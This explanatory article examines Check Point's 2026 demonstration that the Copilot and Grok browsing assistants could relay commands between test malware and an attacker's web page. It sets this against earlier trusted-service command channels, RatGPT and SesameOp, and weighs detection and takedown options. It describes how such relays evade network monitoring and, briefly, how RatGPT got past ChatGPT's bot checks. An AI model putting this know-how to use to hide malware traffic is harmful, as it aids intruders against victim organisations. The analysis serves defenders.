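# Check Point's demonstration of AI assistants as covert malware channels

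## How malware receives orders through trusted services

On 17 February 2026, the security company Check Point reported that two web-browsing AI assistants, Microsoft Copilot and xAI's Grok, could pass messages between malicious software (malware) on an infected computer and the attacker controlling it. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) describes a demonstration that the company's researchers built and ran. In a shorter post, Check Point said it had not seen attackers use the technique in active campaigns.

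### The command channel

Infecting a computer is usually only the start of an intrusion. The attacker may be on another continent and may not yet know whose machine the malware has reached or what is stored on it. Someone has to look around, decide what to take and send the next instruction. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the advisory *Fast Flux* in April 2025 with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The advisory says malware has to "call home" to report its status and receive further orders.

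Malware receives orders through a command channel, known in the security literature as command and control, or C2. It has its own category in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The malware also uses the channel to send back descriptions of the machine, the results of earlier orders and, in many cases, stolen files. If defenders cut the channel, the malware remains on the computer, but the attacker can no longer send it orders.

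Defenders can look for a command channel on the endpoint, the computer or phone itself, where security software can observe which programs are running and what they do. They can also look at the edge of the network, where firewalls and filters handle traffic leaving the organisation for the internet. Encryption usually hides the contents of that traffic, so defenders rely heavily on its destination. If a computer in the accounts department starts exchanging data at night with a server nobody in the company has ever contacted, it is worth investigating. Craig Young, a researcher at the security firm Tripwire, told Information Security Buzz in December 2015 that many security departments would recognise command traffic because it goes to unexpected places.

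Security companies keep lists of domains (the names under which websites appear on the internet) and numerical addresses with poor reputations, and an organisation's filtering software blocks traffic to them. CISA recommends blocking both, but its advisory on fast flux shows how this can fail. In fast flux, attackers keep changing the numerical addresses behind a single domain, typically every three to five minutes, so an address is out of use by the time anyone blocks it. Blocking the domain itself works better, but it has to happen quickly because most of the malicious activity from such domains takes place within a few days of their first use.

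Attackers can also use a relay, a service that passes messages between the malware and the attacker's own servers so that the two never connect directly. MITRE ATT&CK files relays under "proxy" and lists several reasons to use one, including avoiding that direct connection and using communication paths the victim already trusts. Anyone watching the infected computer's traffic sees the relay's address but not the attacker's. A filter can block an obscure rented server as suspicious, but blocking a relay on a Google or Microsoft service would also stop legitimate work that depends on that service.

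### Hiding inside a service that everyone uses

Trusted-service abuse is the practice of hiding malicious traffic inside a well-known service that networks normally allow. The Hacker News, in its report on Check Point's work, noted that it is also commonly called living off trusted sites. The practice appeals to attackers because computers on the network were probably connecting to the service long before the infection, so a little more traffic to it attracts no attention. The service also encrypts its connections, which keeps the content from casual inspection. The attacker does not need to find a flaw in the service, because the service only has to work as it does for every other customer.

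The practice is well established. MITRE ATT&CK's *Web Service* (2020), which covers the two-way form of this abuse, lists more than 50 groups, malware families and campaigns that have used it, through services ranging from calendars and blogs to cloud storage. Check Point Research wrote that abusing legitimate services for command channels was nothing new and named Gmail, Dropbox and Notion as examples, each of which has a documented case.

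The Gmail case involved Turla, an espionage group that had been active for more than ten years when ESET (2020) described a new version of its ComRAT malware. ESET identified at least three targets: two foreign ministries and a national parliament. The operators emailed orders to a Gmail inbox, and the malware collected them through Gmail's ordinary web interface. ESET considered this the malware's most interesting feature because a channel that doesn't rely on a malicious domain can get past some security controls. This version first appeared in 2017 and was still in use in January 2020.

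Dropbox served the same purpose in a 2015 campaign against newspapers, radio and television outlets in Hong Kong. The security firm FireEye attributed the campaign to a Chinese group known as admin@338 in a press release, which IT Voice republished as *FireEye Finds Chinese APT Group Attacked Hong Kong Media Outlets*. Recorded Future's *BlueBravo Uses Ambassador Lure to Deploy GraphicalNeutrino Malware* describes malware found in October 2022 that used Notion, a business tool for notes and databases. The malware came from a group whose activity overlaps with operations previously attributed to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Recorded Future found no victims, though the lure suggested that the group was targeting embassy staff. The group had earlier used Trello, Firebase and Dropbox.

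The fullest public account of this technique is *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group published eight days after Check Point's report. It describes an espionage campaign that Google and its partners had just disrupted. Google suspects that the group behind the campaign, which it calls UNC2814, has links to China. By 18 February the investigators had confirmed 53 victims in 42 countries, mostly telecommunications companies and government bodies, and suspected infections in at least 20 more countries. The attackers left orders in a Google Sheets spreadsheet, and their malware, GRIDTIDE, read them, carried them out and wrote the results back.

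Google said the attackers relied on Google Sheets working as intended, not on a security vulnerability in its products. One of the infected machines held names, telephone numbers, dates of birth and national identity numbers. Google did not directly observe the group taking data, but it expected that the group had used its access to do so.

Investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found the campaign through an endpoint alert about a program behaving suspiciously on a customer's server, not through the traffic to Google Sheets. Malware still has to run on the infected machine and do things that ordinary programs rarely do, so it can be detected there even when its traffic looks legitimate. Young said in 2015 that it was impossible to tell malicious Dropbox sessions from real ones, which may be fair for an observer who sees only the traffic at the edge of a network.

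### What the provider can take away

An attacker who uses someone else's service can lose access if the owner withdraws it. According to Check Point Research, the provider usually does this by blocking the account, revoking the API key, or suspending the tenant (the area of a cloud service set aside for one customer). In the Hong Kong case, FireEye alerted Dropbox, which blocked the credential that the malware used to reach its storage. According to the release, blocking the credential disrupted the command channel in every version of the malware that FireEye had observed. Google went further in 2026, when it closed the attackers' cloud projects, disabled their accounts and revoked their access to the spreadsheets.

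These measures work because the malware has to identify itself to the service. It can sign in to an account under a registered name, as ComRAT did when it opened its operators' Gmail inbox. It can also connect through an application programming interface (API), which a service provides for other software to use, with an API key, a secret code that identifies a paying or registered program. GRIDTIDE connected through an API with credentials for an account that the attackers controlled. Either way, the provider knows which customer is making each request, so it can look up what else that customer has done and shut that customer out without disturbing anyone else.

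Anonymous access means using a service without an account, a login or an API key. Many websites allow this, and in February 2026 both Copilot and Grok would answer a visitor who had not signed in. Check Point Research made anonymous access a condition of its test because, as the earlier cases suggest, it leaves the provider with no key to revoke and possibly no account to block. The provider can still restrict anonymous visitors or require everyone to sign in, but either change affects all its users, whereas Dropbox only had to cancel one credential.

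Closing an attacker's account, the older remedy, is only a partial one, however. Somebody has to discover the malware and trace it to an account before the provider can act, and that can take years. Google's list of technical traces from UNC2814 covers infrastructure the group had used since at least 2023. Closing an account also leaves the malware on the victim's computer, and an attacker can open another account or use several services, as the group that Recorded Future followed did. Google expected UNC2814 to work hard to rebuild its operation. Anonymous access therefore deprives defenders of a useful but slow tool.

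### What a browsing assistant does with a web page

A browsing assistant is an AI chatbot that can open a web page on request and report its contents. Whether it can serve as a relay depends on which computer opens the page.

**Example – An employee asks for a summary**

An employee who wants to know what has changed in a supplier's terms of sale pastes the page's address into Copilot and asks for a summary. The employee's browser sends the request to Microsoft, whose servers download the page from the supplier's website and pass its text to the language model. The model writes the summary, and Microsoft sends it to the employee's browser. The employee's computer never connects to the supplier's website.

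Check Point Research reports that both assistants respond to the user's message by requesting the page, retrieving its content and returning it in the answer. This makes no practical difference to the user, but it changes what the company's network filter records. If the employee had opened the page directly, the filter would have recorded the supplier's domain and could have compared it with a list of domains with bad reputations. When Copilot fetches the page instead, the filter records a visit to Copilot, and any check on the page itself has to happen at Microsoft.

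The relay works the same way, with malware in place of the employee and a page the attacker controls in place of the supplier's. The malware sends information out in its request to the assistant and receives the attacker's reply in the assistant's answer. The infected computer exchanges data only with Copilot or Grok, never with the attacker's server. In the Gmail, Dropbox and Google Sheets cases, the attackers kept their messages inside the trusted service, under an account that the provider could find and close. A browsing assistant instead fetches the message from outside the service.

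The malware is the AI assistant's user and requests the attacker's reply itself, so the relay does not depend on prompt injection, in which someone plants text where an AI system will read it so that the system acts against its user's wishes.

The Hacker News stressed that an attacker must already have compromised the computer by some other means and installed malware on it before using this technique. The assistant then serves as a channel to the malware, as the spreadsheet did for GRIDTIDE. Google has not been able to determine how GRIDTIDE first got into its victims' networks.

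### Why workplaces let AI traffic out

Such a relay is of little use on a network that blocks the assistant, but most of the reasons for not blocking it are ordinary business ones. Staff use assistants to draft, translate, search and write code. Software companies have also built them into browsers, office suites and programming tools, so blocking the underlying domains may break products that the organisation has paid for. Check Point Research observed that AI domains are often allowed by default and that organisations rarely treat them as a sensitive destination for outbound traffic. CSO Online's *Hackers can turn Grok, Copilot into covert command-and-control channels, researchers warn* (2026) described security teams as racing to enable such tools, and said that the domains are often exempt from deeper inspection, in which an organisation examines the content of its traffic as well as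 the destination.

Neither source gives the number of organisations this describes. Check Point also has a commercial interest in the gap, because it sells a product for inspecting AI traffic, which it recommends at the end of its post. The general claim is still plausible, because webmail and cloud storage also became useful to attackers once they were part of normal office work.

The cover an assistant provides varies by workplace. According to MITRE ATT&CK, popular services provide cover because computers on the network were likely already using them before the compromise. Another Copilot session is unremarkable in a company where staff have Copilot open all day, but in one where nobody uses Grok, the first connection to it gives defenders as much reason to investigate as a connection to any unknown server.

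## What Check Point demonstrated in February 2026

Check Point Research, the company's threat research team, built a small test to find out whether malware could use a browsing assistant as a relay, and got it to work through both Copilot and Grok. The team's technical report of 17 February 2026 describes the test in detail. In a shorter post on the company's blog, Check Point is more cautious about how close the threat is.

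### The two conditions

The researchers required a service that anyone could use without an account or an API key, and whose assistant could open an outside web page they chose, send information to it, and bring information back. An assistant that answers only from its training cannot act as a relay.

Copilot and Grok met both conditions. Check Point Research does not say how many other services it tried or whether any failed, so the result does not show how common this combination was among AI assistants in early 2026. The technical report's summary refers to platforms "such as" Grok and Copilot, which could suggest a longer list, but the account of the test names only those two.

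VPN Central's *Hackers Weaponize Grok and Copilot for Stealth Malware C2 Channels* also names ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity as susceptible to the same technique, but Check Point published no tests of them.

Microsoft uses the Copilot name for several products. Check Point tested the chatbot on Copilot's public website, which answered people who had not signed in. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read an organisation's own emails, is a separate product. It had a flaw that month that was unrelated to the relay. Check Point Research's *23rd February* (2026), a weekly bulletin of security news, reported that the flaw let it summarise emails that confidentiality labels should have protected.

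### The cat site and the calculator

The researchers played both the attacker, whose web page the assistant would read, and the victim, whose infected computer would carry out the order in the assistant's answer. As the attacker, they registered a domain and put up a mock fan site for Siamese cats, built with an AI tool's help. They first tried the exchange by hand in an ordinary browser, without signing in. Both assistants opened the page and repeated the order the researchers had placed there.

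Malware has to operate without a person at the keyboard, so the researchers then wrote a small Windows program to carry out the same exchange automatically. The program collected basic information about its host computer, sent it out through the assistant, read the reply and followed the instructions in it. Check Point Research reports that this worked with both services.

The order was to open the Windows calculator, and the calculator opened. Security researchers often use the calculator to show that an outside instruction has made a computer run a program, because it is harmless and easy to see on the screen. A criminal could have used the same channel to run a harmful program.

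The assistants had safeguards against obviously malicious requests, and these did not prevent the exchange.

Some confirmation comes from outside Check Point. In a statement to the security news site BleepingComputer, Microsoft thanked Check Point Research for identifying and responsibly reporting "this proof of concept", a working example built to show that something can be done, and did not dispute the result. Punto Informatico's *Grok e Copilot usati per il controllo remoto dei malware* reproduces the statement in Italian.

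The researchers described their program as intentionally simple and wrote that it could easily be extended to behave more like real malware. That is a reasonable expectation, since a channel that can deliver one command can presumably deliver another, but the published results cover only the simple program.

### The computer is already infected

The scenario starts after an attacker has put malware on the victim's computer. Check Point Research covers that step in a sentence and did not test it, because the researchers were running their own program. A real attacker would have to get past the computer's defenses before the assistant became useful. PhoneWorld's *Hackers Can Abuse Copilot and Grok as Invisible AI Malware Channels* gives phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into opening something harmful) and exploiting software flaws as possible ways in, and says that Copilot and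 Grok "do not infect systems on their own".

A Microsoft spokesperson also stressed that attackers on compromised systems will always try to use whatever services are available, including AI services, according to Techzine's *AI platforms open new route for malware campaigns*. Microsoft has an interest in putting it that way because it moves attention from Copilot to the infection, but the point is correct for this demonstration, which began with the program already running.

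The assistant returned text to the researchers' program, as it would to any visitor, but could not run anything on the test computer. The program opened the calculator. The assistant therefore does not infect the computer or spread malware to others.

This also means that employees do not infect their computers by asking Copilot to summarise a page. The test program opened its own anonymous session with the assistant and did not need anyone's account or earlier conversations, so employees who never use Copilot are no safer from this technique if the malware is on their computer and the network allows the connection.

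The demonstration concerns what an attacker can do after breaking in, and does not change the chance of a break-in. The relay works only if malware is already running on one of the organisation's computers.

### What the researchers did not measure

One successful run is enough to show that the relay is possible. Check Point published no figures on detection, reliability, data volume or performance on a real corporate network, so the demonstration doesn't establish how useful the relay would be to an attacker.

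#### Detection by security products

Check Point argues that the traffic looks similar to normal AI use. Neither of its two texts reports testing the program on a computer with security software installed to see whether the software raised an alert, and neither names a product that missed or caught the program.

Some coverage filled this gap with claims stated as fact. TechRadar's *AI assistants are no longer just productivity tools* asserts that the traffic triggers no security alarms because it is legitimate AI traffic. VPN Central lists five kinds of security control that supposedly fail against the relay, including analysis of unusual behaviour. Neither article cites a test of a security product.

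#### Reliability over time

Check Point Research does not report how many times it ran the program, how often a run failed or how many days the method kept working. These numbers would be useful because an AI assistant may word its answer to the same question differently each time, while malware needs commands in a form it can read. Providers also change their websites without notice and may limit how much an anonymous visitor can do.

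An intruder who wants to stay in a network for months needs a channel that lasts as long. The Gmail version of ComRAT was in use for more than two years. Check Point's demonstration opened a calculator once or twice, which is weak evidence that a browsing assistant could provide a similarly durable channel.

#### Volume of data

The test program sent out basic information about one computer and received a short command in return. The demonstration had no victim, and the researchers do not report sending any documents, although Check Point Research writes in its conclusion that "victim data flows out" through the assistant. They give no figure for how much information one request could carry.

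Commands and short descriptions of a machine take up very little space, while stolen files can run to many gigabytes. The relay might therefore work well for commands but be impractical for files, though neither publication settles this.

#### Use on a real corporate network

According to the company blog, the work took place in a "controlled research setting". Neither publication describes the network or mentions whether it had a filter, a firewall or any rule about public AI assistants. Check Point based its claims about corporate networks on its general observations of how organisations treat AI traffic, and did not try the program inside such an organisation.

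Ratings of the danger to particular industries have even less support. VPN Central rates the exposure of finance, healthcare and government as "Critical" and mentions wire transfers and the control of medical devices. The demonstration involved none of these industries, and the article cites no incident or measurement to justify the ratings.

### A discovery or a future technique

Check Point's technical report and company blog describe the same work differently. The first line of the report's summary says Check Point Research "has discovered" that certain AI assistants can be abused as covert relays. The blog says the company has identified "a potential future attack technique" and that assistants "could, in the future" be used this way. Only the blog mentions that the company had seen no active campaigns using the relay.

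Both "discovered" and "future" are defensible, but either can mislead. The researchers did discover that two public services would pass messages for a program in this way. This already worked when they tried it, so "future" fits criminal use of the capability but not the capability itself. "Discovered" is more likely to cause confusion, because security companies also use it when they find malware on a customer's computers. Someone who reads only the summary could easily think that had happened here.

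The researchers use more careful language later in the technical report. They call the relay their "proposed attack scenario" and explain that they set their two conditions to test whether it was possible.

The two texts also differ on how widely the finding applies. According to the technical report, any AI service that can fetch web pages has "a similar level of abuse potential", especially if anonymous visitors can use it. In the blog, this becomes "a degree of abuse potential". The blog's version fits the evidence better, because the researchers reported on two services that met both of their conditions. Those results cannot show how an assistant that requires a login, or more tightly limits the pages it opens, would have behaved.

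Both publications devote much of their space to a forecast that malware will increasingly use AI models to decide what to do next. The demonstration did not test this, because the researchers had written the command in advance and the assistant only delivered it.

### Headlines that describe an attack

Several outlets reported the demonstration as something criminals were already doing. VPN Central wrote in its headline that hackers "weaponize" Grok and Copilot, and opened its article by claiming that attackers "now tunnel" their communications through AI platforms. It attributed the technique to a Check Point demonstration only in the next sentence.

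The Italian headline in Punto Informatico translates as "Grok and Copilot used for the remote control of malware", and the article adds that cybercriminals exploit the chatbots' browsing features. It also incorrectly says that the chatbot runs the commands on the victim's computer. In the demonstration, the chatbot relayed the command as text and the researchers' program ran it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Assistants Used as Covert Command-and-Control Relays* has a milder version of the problem. "Used" suggests that this is already happening, although the article correctly describes a proof of concept. Prasad's *Threat Alert* (2026), published by the IT services company ProArch on 20 March, has the same problem. The rest of its title refers to malware using AI assistants as covert channels, but the text dates the technique to a demonstration in February. A security team that received the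 article as an alert might reasonably start looking for an outbreak, even though none had been reported.

TechRadar made a different mistake in its headline, which said experts warn that Copilot and Grok can be "hijacked to spread malware". The assistants did not spread malware in the demonstration, and the article's own explanation begins with a device the attacker has already infected. "Hijacked" is also doubtful, because the researchers used both services as anonymous visitors and did not take control of either.

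Check Point Research added to the confusion in its bulletin of 23 February by listing the relay under "AI Threats" and describing it in the present tense, as something that malware does, without mentioning that the malware was the company's own test program. Neither the layout nor the wording distinguishes this experiment from the next entry, a real campaign in which a Russian-speaking criminal group used commercial AI tools against 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries.

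Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), a longer survey of how criminals were using AI, came out on 29 March and does not mention the relay.

Other outlets were accurate in the same amount of space. The Hacker News wrote in its headline that researchers had shown the two assistants "can" be abused. Turner conveyed the uncertainty with "may" in the title *AI-Driven Malware May Use Chatbots as Command Channels*. *Check Point*, an article on the Finnish trade site ETN, says in its second sentence that the technique was demonstrated in a research setting and has not yet been observed in an active campaign.

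Grok has a different role in real malware reported that September. *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) describes a botnet, a network of infected computers under one operator's control, whose malware uses Grok to choose among predefined actions.

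## Would the relay be hard to detect and shut down?

Check Point argues that the relay would give defenders more trouble than the trusted services attackers have used before. Its argument has three premises:

1. Workplaces allow AI services by default.
2. The relay's traffic resembles ordinary AI use.
3. With anonymous access, there is no account or key to cancel.

If all three premises hold, this channel should be harder for defenders to detect and shut down than earlier ones. But the first two were already true of Gmail, Dropbox and Google Sheets, so alone they make the relay only about as hard to find as those channels. The claim that it is harder to deal with depends mainly on the third.

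### Do workplaces allow AI services by default?

Nearly all large organisations now let some AI traffic out of their networks. Netskope, which sells network security software, found that by July 2026 more than 95% of the organisations in its customer data used a chatbot at least once a week. In the median organisation, 59% of users used AI applications every week, up from 34% a year earlier.

Many organisations also block AI services. In Netskope's data for October 2024 to October 2025, 90% of organisations blocked at least one AI application, and the average organisation blocked ten. Desai, Bates and Shanker (2026), in *AI is Now Default Enterprise Accelerator*, report that business customers of the security company Zscaler blocked 39% of all attempts to reach AI services in 2025. That was down from an earlier Zscaler figure of 59.9%, cited in Cloud Security Alliance's *What AI Risks Are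 Hiding in Your Apps?* Because these figures count attempts rather than organisations, a few strict companies with persistent staff could account for much of the 39%. Even so, it is hard to reconcile that figure with the idea that organisations generally let AI traffic through.

The relay also works only if the organisation doesn't block the AI service it uses. Grok was among the most frequently blocked AI applications until its use began to grow in April 2025, and by October 2025, 28% of the organisations in Netskope's data used it. Electronics Media's *Shadow AI risks proliferate*, which covers an earlier Netskope study, placed Grok among both the ten most used and the ten most blocked applications. Netskope's figure for Microsoft 365 Copilot was 52%, but that is the workplace product, and Check Point tested the public Copilot website.

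An employer could allow the work version of Copilot and block the public one, because Microsoft lists the two under different web addresses. Microsoft advises against blocking the work version at the network level, since that can break the Office applications that contain it, but this advice does not cover the public site.

Account-based controls are less precise. *Microsoft says use tenant restrictions to block personal Copilot access* (2026), a post on the IT administrator's blog Adam Fowler IT, examines tenant restrictions, a Microsoft feature that limits which accounts people can sign in with. Microsoft's list of supported uses does not mention Copilot, and administrators who want to block personal Microsoft accounts have to block them for everyone. Because Check Point's test involved no sign-in, blocking the public site's address would be more direct.

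Many organisations cannot control AI traffic selectively. Netskope's *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* presents a survey of 1,253 security and IT professionals, conducted in early 2026 by the research firm Cybersecurity Insiders with Netskope's support. Of the respondents, 42% could only block or allow an AI application as a whole, and 12% could reliably tell personal from corporate use of the same application. Organisations limited to blocking or allowing a whole application can block one that nobody needs, but they have to let all of its traffic through if staff need it.

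A policy against AI use may also do little to keep AI traffic off the network. BetaNews' *Companies block GenAI but workers still use it* (2025) summarises a Fortanix survey of 1,000 executives, in which 97% said their companies blocked or restricted generative AI. Yet 66% used it for work, and 64% reached the tools through personal email accounts. "Restricted" could mean anything from a firewall rule to a written policy.

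Most of these figures come from companies that sell AI security products, and the customer data describe organisations that already pay for filtering. Smaller firms probably have less control. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) included 2,112 businesses of all sizes between August and December 2025. It found that 31% were using, adopting or considering AI, and that only 24% of those had security practices for managing its risks. The survey did not cover network rules, but a firm without AI security practices has probably never decided whether to allow Copilot or Grok.

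The first premise is therefore true of many workplaces, particularly those that have never made a decision about AI, but not of workplaces in general.

### Does the traffic look like ordinary AI use?

Check Point wrote that the traffic looks similar to normal AI use "from a network perspective". That describes only what people monitoring the network would see. Three other parties could notice the relay, and each has different information.

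| Observer | What it can observe | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Network monitor | The AI service's address and the time and size of each exchange; also the content, if the organisation decrypts it | The provider's connection to the attacker's site |
| Security software on the endpoint | Which program opens the connection and what that program does before and after | What happens on the provider's servers |
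| AI provider | The request, the page its servers fetch and the answer | What the program does with the answer |
| Host of the attacker's site | Visits from the provider's servers and the pages they request | The infected computer |

#### The network monitor

Relay traffic is hardest to tell from ordinary AI use when only its destination is visible, and most organisations see little more than that. In the Cybersecurity Insiders survey, 6% of respondents reported complete visibility into AI use, 45% could see only the applications they managed, 35% saw only which domains their computers contacted, and 14% had no meaningful visibility. The problem may be growing. IT Brief UK reports that in a survey of 750 business leaders by AvePoint and Osterman Research, the share who could not tell whether staff were using unapproved AI tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year.

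An organisation can decrypt its outbound traffic, examine it and encrypt it again, but few do so thoroughly. In SC Media's *Five ways SASE helps with TLS inspection*, an executive at Cato Networks, which sells such inspection, writes that nearly half of 2,500 companies used it and only 3% inspected all the relevant traffic. He says companies hold back because inspection breaks some applications, takes constant maintenance and exposes private communications.

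A monitor that can't read the content can still record when and how often a computer contacts an AI service. Check Point Research advises defenders to watch for automated and unusual patterns of use, which helps only if the relay's traffic differs from an employee's. Automation is becoming a weaker clue, however, as organisations make more use of agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. Netskope found that agents were the main reason the typical organisation's weekly AI prompts rose from 1,498 to 4,731 in a year. It also found that 75% of organisations used Claude Code, a coding agent that almost none had used a year earlier.

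According to Netskope, much of that legitimate automation, such as agents and internal tools, usually connects to addresses meant for software, such as api.openai.com, while people visit chat websites such as chatgpt.com. Steady, machine-like traffic to a public chat website is therefore still unusual, but a monitor that records only domains may not be able to distinguish it from a busy employee's traffic.

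#### Security software on the endpoint

On the computer itself, the relay looks much less like ordinary use. In Check Point's test, an unfamiliar program contacted the assistant and then started another program because of the answer, whereas an employee who wants a summary asks for it in a browser and reads it.

SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 SOC Survey Exposes Critical Gaps* (2025) reports that 85% of analysts named endpoint alerts as their main trigger for a response. An endpoint alert led Mandiant to the Google Sheets campaign. But coverage is uneven. In the UK survey, 81% of businesses had up-to-date malware protection, but only 32% had used tools designed for security monitoring in the previous year.

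So many legitimate programs now contact AI services that doing so does not make a program suspicious. Desai and colleagues counted more than 3,400 applications that generate AI traffic, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Security software can still check whether the program belongs to a product the organisation has installed, and what the program does after it receives an answer. It is unknown how well these checks would work against the relay.

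#### The AI provider

The AI provider has the fullest view of the exchange, because its servers handle both the request and the page, and encryption on the way to the service hides nothing from it. Check Point Research indirectly concedes this when it describes malware that carries its own AI model as stealthier because outside AI providers cannot observe the model's inputs or outputs.

A provider can also compare sessions from many places. A company with one infected computer sees only one machine visiting Copilot, but Microsoft could see anonymous visitors in several countries asking for the same obscure page, even if no single visit looked odd.

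The relay would be hard to detect because people so often ask assistants to summarise web pages, and the provider cannot tell from the request whether a person or a piece of malware will use the answer. Close scrutiny would also mean examining the conversations of many innocent users. Neither Check Point publication mentions Microsoft or xAI noticing the test before the researchers reported it, but a few runs of a small program would have given them little to notice.

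#### The host of the attacker's site

The attacker's web page has to be hosted on a server, often one that belongs to a hosting company. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. The logs of the attacker's site would show requests from the AI provider's servers, not from the victims' computers. A small site that gets nearly all its visits from one AI company would be unusual.

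Hosting companies do not routinely study their customers' visitors, and the attacker chooses the host, so the site's logs are more useful for investigating a relay than for discovering one. Once someone has identified the site, its logs could show when the relay was active, and the assistant's provider could match those times to its own records to look for other victims.

### Why unusual AI use is a weak signal

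A security team might look for computers that use AI in unusual ways, but infected computers are much rarer than unusual users. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that a small percentage of users account for a disproportionate amount of AI activity, so a detector that looks for heavy use will mostly flag people who simply use AI a lot.

**Example – One infected computer among 10,000**

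In a hypothetical example, a company has 10,000 computers, one of which is infected. Its detector for unusual AI use flags the infected computer but also wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, or about 100. The security team then has about 101 alerts, of which one is real. If each alert takes 20 minutes to check, checking them all takes about 34 hours.

In this example, a computer that the detector flags is about 100 times as likely to be infected as one chosen at random. But only one in 10,000 computers is infected, so a flagged computer has only about a 1% chance of being infected.

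A second signal would greatly reduce the number of computers to check. Suppose the company's endpoint software also raises an alert when an unfamiliar program starts other programs, and that this alert too catches the infected computer and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. If the two kinds of false alarm are unrelated, only about one of the 100 wrongly flagged computers will set off both. The team then has about two computers to check, including the infected one.

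In practice the false alarms would overlap. A programmer trying out a new coding agent might easily set off both alerts. If 20 of the 100 clean computers did so, the team would have 21 to check, including the infected one, which would take about seven hours instead of 34. Requiring both signals also means missing more infections. If each signal detected the infected computer 80% of the time, independently of the other, both would detect it only 64% of the time. A team can limit that loss by using the second signal to decide which alerts to check first, rather than which to discard.

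Many teams would struggle to combine signals in this way. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) drew on 444 responses from security operations staff. According to Security MEA's *24% of Cyber Leaders Cite Visibility Gaps as Top SOC Challenge*, respondents complained of too many unconnected alerts and too little shared context. The 24% in that headline represents about 17 people from a separate group of 69 executives.

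### Is there nothing left to cancel?

The third premise is accurate but incomplete. An anonymous session gives the provider no credential like the one Dropbox cancelled, but the relay depends on things other than an account.

The provider can block a particular page for everyone, signed in or not, through its fetching function, the part of the service that opens web pages. This is about as narrow as cancelling a credential, because it affects only people who want that page. The page's address can also partly substitute for an account in an investigation. If the provider keeps records of what its servers fetch, it can search them for every session that requested the page.

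Check Point reports that Microsoft confirmed the findings and changed Copilot's web fetching, which required no account or key. Check Point does not describe the change or report repeating the test afterwards, so its effect is unknown. The researchers also reported their findings to xAI, but neither publication mentions a response.

OpenAI has described a more general restriction. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, the system checks whether an independent index of the public web has already recorded that exact address. If not, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the same mechanism covers its Atlas browser and Deep Research tool. OpenAI built the mechanism to stop prompt injection from leaking a user's private data, and has not published a test against a relay, where the malware itself is the user.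 But the safeguard shows that a provider can control what its assistant opens without knowing who is asking.

Unlike the Gmail, Dropbox and Google Sheets channels, the relay also depends on the attacker's own site. The hosting company can take that site offline, and the registrar can suspend its domain name. If the attacker has only one site, removing it cuts off every infected computer that depends on it, whichever assistant the malware uses.

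The victim's organisation cannot block the attacker's site alone, because its filter never handles the connection to that site. It has to persuade Microsoft, xAI or a hosting company to act, and a host may be slow to answer or in a country where complaints achieve little. Attackers can also replace a site, as they could a closed account.

The organisation can still cut the channel at its own end by blocking the assistant's address, for everyone or for the departments that do not need it, or by disconnecting the infected computer. Disconnecting the computer works equally well whether the malware communicates through Gmail, Dropbox or an AI assistant, and it also stops whatever else the malware is doing on that computer.

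All of these measures, including cancelling a key, have to wait until someone finds the malware. SesameOp, malware that communicated through OpenAI's platform, used valid credentials that a provider can cancel. But according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it had apparently been active for several months before anyone detected it.

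## Other cases of AI services carrying malware traffic

AI services had carried messages between malware and its controller before February 2026. Researchers in Luxembourg used ChatGPT this way in 2023, and in 2025 Microsoft found real intruders using OpenAI's developer platform for the same purpose. Much of what Check Point demonstrated therefore had a precedent, although both earlier cases required a credential.

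### A 2023 demonstration with ChatGPT plugins

*RatGPT* (Beckerich, Plein and Coronado, 2023) described a relay based on the same general idea two and a half years before Check Point's report. The researchers' test program ran on a computer standing in for a victim's. It sent information out and received commands by asking ChatGPT to open a web page the researchers controlled.

The researchers had first planned to use ChatGPT's own browsing feature, but OpenAI switched it off in early July 2023, so they turned to plugins, add-ons that connected ChatGPT to outside services. They needed a plugin that could browse the web and open any address the user gave it, and found very few that could. Check Point later set almost the same condition for the assistants it tested.

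The relay worked, but it was unreliable. During the project, some plugins disappeared from ChatGPT's list and others could no longer connect to the researchers' server. Each time, the relay stopped working until the researchers found another plugin.

ChatGPT's website also had checks to block automated programs, and the test program often triggered them. The researchers got through several times, but doing so became harder as the work went on.

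ChatGPT's limit on messages to its GPT-4 model in a given period caused further trouble. The program used one message whenever it checked for new orders and another whenever it sent something back, and it had used six before it received its first order. An attacker could stay within such a limit by checking less often, but the malware would then respond more slowly.

The last obstacle was ChatGPT's unreliable output. The researchers had it write part of the program's code while the program was running, and that code was sometimes incomplete. The program then failed to recognise commands, or recognised them but did not carry them out.

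Some of these problems were gone by 2026. Copilot and Grok could open web pages themselves, so the relay no longer depended on a plugin that might disappear. Check Point's program was also complete before it ran and needed the assistant only to repeat a command correctly. Usage limits and bot checks remained, and Check Point Research acknowledged that both can interfere with automated visits. The RatGPT paper gives some idea of the problems a longer test might have encountered, although its evidence comes from a different service in 2023.

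Beckerich and colleagues also wrote that their simulated attack escaped intrusion detection systems, which search network traffic for signs of an attack, but they did not describe using one in the experiment. They inferred that the relay would escape detection because networks widely treat connections to AI models as legitimate. Check Point made the same inference in 2026.

The RatGPT program did need a credential. It contained access tokens, which let a program act as a signed-in ChatGPT user, so OpenAI could have linked its requests to an account and closed it.

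### A real intrusion that used OpenAI to store messages

Microsoft's incident response team discovered the SesameOp malware in July 2025 while investigating a break-in at an unnamed organisation. The intruders had been inside the network for several months, and Microsoft concluded that they wanted long-term access for espionage. Mishcon de Reya stated that SesameOp itself had apparently been active for months, but Microsoft did not say when the malware arrived.

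Microsoft's investigators found the malware while checking legitimate programs for unusual files, not by noticing its traffic to OpenAI. They had already found other malicious tools on the network.

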